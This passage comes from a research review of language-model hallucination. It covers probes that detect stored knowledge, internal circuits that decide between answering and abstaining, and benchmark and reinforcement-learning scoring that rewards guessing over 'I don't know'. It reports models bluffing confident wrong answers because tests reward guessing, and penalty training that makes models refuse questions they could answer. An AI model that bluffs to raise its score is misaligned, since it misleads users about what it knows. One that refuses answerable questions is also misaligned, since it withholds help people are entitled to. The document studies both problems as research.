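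The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

For the Volvo B58, the candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight right-wrong pairs. The model's answer probabilities ranked three of the eight correctly, for a $K$ of 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. Across all the questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

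In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answers that sampling had missed to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling it, so these results don't show that the models could have stated the facts. Some of the 9% may also be luck, since a random ranking of one right answer and four wrong ones would put the right one first one time in five. But a model that stored nothing about the bus would be unlikely to favour the right company so consistently across many questions, and the overall gap appeared in all three models and all four subjects. Some errors that look like missing knowledge in the resampling test are therefore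 failures to retrieve stored information.

### Internal signals for answering or abstaining

A model can avoid giving a wrong answer by declining to answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, declined questions about people by default, and that internal signals for familiar names suppressed this default. When they artificially activated those signals for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess. The same failure could occur in ordinary use when a name is familiar from the training data but has few facts attached to it.

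Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used questions with no known answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. They mixed these with answerable questions and measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

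$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in C} z_t(x)-\max_{t\in A} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $A$ is the set of tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know", and $C$ is every other token. A model tends to answer when $\Delta$ is positive and abstain when it is negative. The sign of $\Delta$ matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of them. In those cases, the models tended to answer even though their internal activity often contained evidence that they should not.

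To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. The components that mattered were a small group, 5.2% of the total in the median model. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers and those that promote abstaining in later ones. The researchers then multiplied the output of each group by up to three:

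| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that promote abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Those that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstaining reduced unsupported answers by a third, but the models then declined more questions that they could have answered. The two error rates add up to between 61 and 63 points in every row, so the models abstained more often but did not get better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Even amplifying the components by a factor of 1,000 did not eliminate unsupported answers. Another experiment raises doubts about these labels, because removing the components labeled as promoting answering caused many more switches from abstaining to answering than from answering to abstaining.

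Training a small classifier on the components' separate contributions worked better than amplifying the components. The classifier decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of $\Delta$, and cut the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. Semantic entropy, tested on the same questions, had an average AUROC of about 0.53, close to chance. A model that declines a question ten times gives ten answers with the same meaning, so entropy can be as low for an unanswerable question as for a known fact.

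The experiments cover only questions that can't be answered from the information available. The Volvo B58 question has an answer, so naming BMW is a different mistake from answering when the model should abstain. Better abstention would prevent that error only if the model's internal activity also differed when the answer was doubtful. But detectors that read this activity were less accurate on repeated errors than on errors that varied.

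## Scoring rules and the choice between guessing and abstaining

In the experiments by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, models answered about 30% of the questions they had no basis for answering. One reason may be how developers score answers in training and testing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing, and argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because most tests reward bluffing.

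### Why a guess beats an abstention

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $q$ of being right scores $q$ points on average, while an abstention scores 0. A birthday guessed at random, for example, scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model's beliefs, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. The proof also covers models that can search the web, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

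The scoring rule can affect a model directly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If abstentions never score, they become rarer. *KARL* (2026) reports that with a reward for correct answers only, abstentions fell to zero early in training, while accuracy kept rising. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made Llama 3.1 8B slightly more accurate on a question-answering benchmark but much more prone to hallucination.

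Developers also use test scores to choose data and training methods, and relying on accuracy can lead them to the wrong choice. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to two OpenAI models. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses produced nearly ten wrong answers for each additional right one.

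### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining.

| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
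| Automatic checks of code or instructions | SWE-bench, IFEval | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench, which uses real user requests, may score a hallucination higher than an abstention. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

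Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and several have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval, for example, includes tasks such as writing a 300-word summary without commas, where abstaining makes no sense. The survey is better evidence of which scores developers compete on than of how researchers measure hallucination, since SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience record abstentions separately.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong every time.

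### Making wrong answers cost something

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. The average score for answering is

$$q-L(1-q)$$

which is positive when $q>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a test designer sets

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is then $(q-t)/(1-t)$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. A test can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

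Three hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions. All three are confident about the same 62 questions and get 60 of them right. On the other 38, the first model always guesses, getting 10 right and 28 wrong, and the second always abstains. The third answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. That chance is 60% on each of 10 questions and about 14% on each of the other 28, so it answers only those 10 and gets 6 right on average.

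| Model | $t=0$, no penalty | $t=0.5$, penalty 1 | $t=0.75$, penalty 3 | $t=0.9$, penalty 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 58 | 54 | 42 |
| Follows the threshold | 70 | 60 | 54 | 42 |

The guessing model outscores the abstaining one only when there is no penalty. At the two highest thresholds, the guessing model would score higher by declining every question. The model that follows the threshold is first or tied for first in every column.

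A real experiment shows the same reversal. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked each model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The starred figures are calculated from the accuracy and the net score.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Net score, before → after |
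| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9%* | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14%* | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15%* | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20%* | 7 → 14 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. A developer who judged the check by accuracy would still have rejected it for all four models.

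### Why the question should state the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question. Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains scores best under some penalties for wrong answers and a model that often guesses scores best under others, and developers are unlikely to agree on the right penalty. If the question states the threshold, one model can adapt and do well at all of them, and the scoring is objective even if the threshold is arbitrary. They also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt this scoring, because one more hallucination test would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing.

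Even without the consistency check, stating the rule raised all four models' net scores at a penalty of 1, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering too often.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, with the scoring rule stated, their method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers, so the improvement there doesn't show that abstaining had stopped lowering accuracy.

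A model has behavioural calibration if, for any stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when that chance is below it. To test this, a researcher asks the same questions at several thresholds and compares the right and wrong answers. The model never has to state its confidence as a number.

Counting abstentions at a single threshold doesn't show whether a model follows the threshold. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point with that line in place, and lowered it by 5.5 points without it. The models were responding to the wording, but the 91% alone could have been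 mistaken for compliance.

Moon therefore also checks individual questions. A model with stable beliefs should never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. One of the 12 versions made this kind of inconsistent decision on 40% of the questions. Another test removed the need for self-knowledge by telling the models the probability that their answer was right. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04.

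### Training with a fixed penalty

If scoring encourages guessing, training with a reward that penalizes errors more than abstentions should reduce guessing. *TruthRL* trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In one comparison, the hallucination rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and a "truthfulness" score rose from 5.3 to 37.2. If that score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its default weights suggest, correct answers rose from about 49% to 57% while errors fell.

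Other results are less favourable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, which implies that some accuracy was lost. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjusted the reward for abstaining during training, using the model's several attempts at each question to estimate whether it knew the answer. This method preserved baseline accuracy and beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 data sets, a modest advantage.

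Training with penalties can also make a model drift towards refusing every question, including those it can solve. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen if answering every question would lose points on average and the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. Lowering that tendency for hard questions then lowers it for easy ones too.

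The drift towards abstaining is hard to reverse because the training signal is proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its starting point, but this term shrinks by the same factor. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, so the training curve appears to show improvement. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve after no more than ten training steps. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered.

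### Training a model to follow any threshold

Training with a fixed penalty for errors teaches a model one level of caution. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach every level at once by stating a random threshold in each training question and applying the matching penalty. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, still behaved much the same at every threshold and refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

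He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. A penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0, but GRPO converts both pairs to −1 and +1. The size of the penalty affects the converted rewards only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare.

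He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. To keep the largest penalties from dominating training, they multiplied all the rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling leaves the break-even point at $t$. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

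Per 100 questions, right answers therefore fell from about 55 to 41 and wrong ones from about 26 to 10. Giving up 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones raises the score a lot when the penalty for an error is 9 points, but only slightly when it is 1. The training did little harm to the model's knowledge. When told to answer every question, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone.

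The averages obscure the model's weakness on factual recall, the kind of question most relevant to hallucination, because most of the eight benchmarks test mathematics, science or reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall, the published shortfalls imply that only about 8% of the model's answers were correct, averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. It could answer about 5% of the questions correctly to begin with, so it abstained more without getting much better at choosing when to abstain. Errors on such questions usually come from missing facts, as He and colleagues note, which leaves few answerable questions for the model to identify.

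After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues trained the model to report its confidence instead, and had software abstain whenever that confidence was below the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is $2c-c^2$ for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2cq-c^2$, which is highest when $c=q$. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if it reports 70%, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%. Che and colleagues recommend a similar method because a model that always gives an answer and a confidence figure can't learn to abstain on every question during training.

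On 100 hard mathematics problems, the model trained this way got 39.5% right when it had to answer, compared with 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the threshold at 0.5, it either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer 78% of the time, up from 39%.

Some of this carried over to SimpleQA, although the training had covered only mathematics. Accuracy stayed at about 6%. The share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer rose from 14% to 54%, so wrong answers fell from roughly 80% or more of the questions to 46% or less. A model that declined every question would have scored 94% on the same measure.

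### Limits of penalty scoring

A penalty for wrong answers can help only if the model has some indication of when it is wrong. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% as the maker of the Volvo B58. If the model used that probability to decide whether to answer, it would still answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose 3 points. It would abstain only at a higher threshold, where it would also abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly.

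Developers can correct a model's confidence using questions with known answers, then apply the threshold with separate software. Moon tried this with the small open models. The models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. These accuracies are close to what the rule requires, but Moon derived the correction from the same set of questions. When Moon derived the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system scored worse at 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

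The right penalty also depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues contrast a wrong expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out that a wrong birthday may be harmless in conversation but dangerous in a hospital. Testing at several stated thresholds avoids choosing one penalty for everything. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when asking a question, so a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly may still misjudge how cautious to be in ordinary use.

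The weakest part of the argument is the link between public leaderboards and the models people use. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The training experiments show that rewarding only correctness can eliminate abstention, but no study discussed here measures how much leaderboards lead developers to choose such rewards. The pressure to guess is plausible, but it hasn't stopped developers from releasing cautious models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which abstains on most questions it can't answer.

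### Changes in published scores

Some prominent scores now penalize errors. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used the net score in 2026. This score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold applies to every question. It is better than a threshold of zero, but too low where an error would do serious harm.

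Artificial Analysis also rewards abstention in its Intelligence Index by adding 5 points for a low conditional rate to the 10 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The survey's ten benchmarks include neither this index nor the net score.

Under the index's formula, an additional right answer can lower a model's score. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions gets 10.04 points. If it correctly answered one of the 9 questions it had abstained on, its conditional rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its score would fall to 10.00. With a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, the additional right answer would raise the score.
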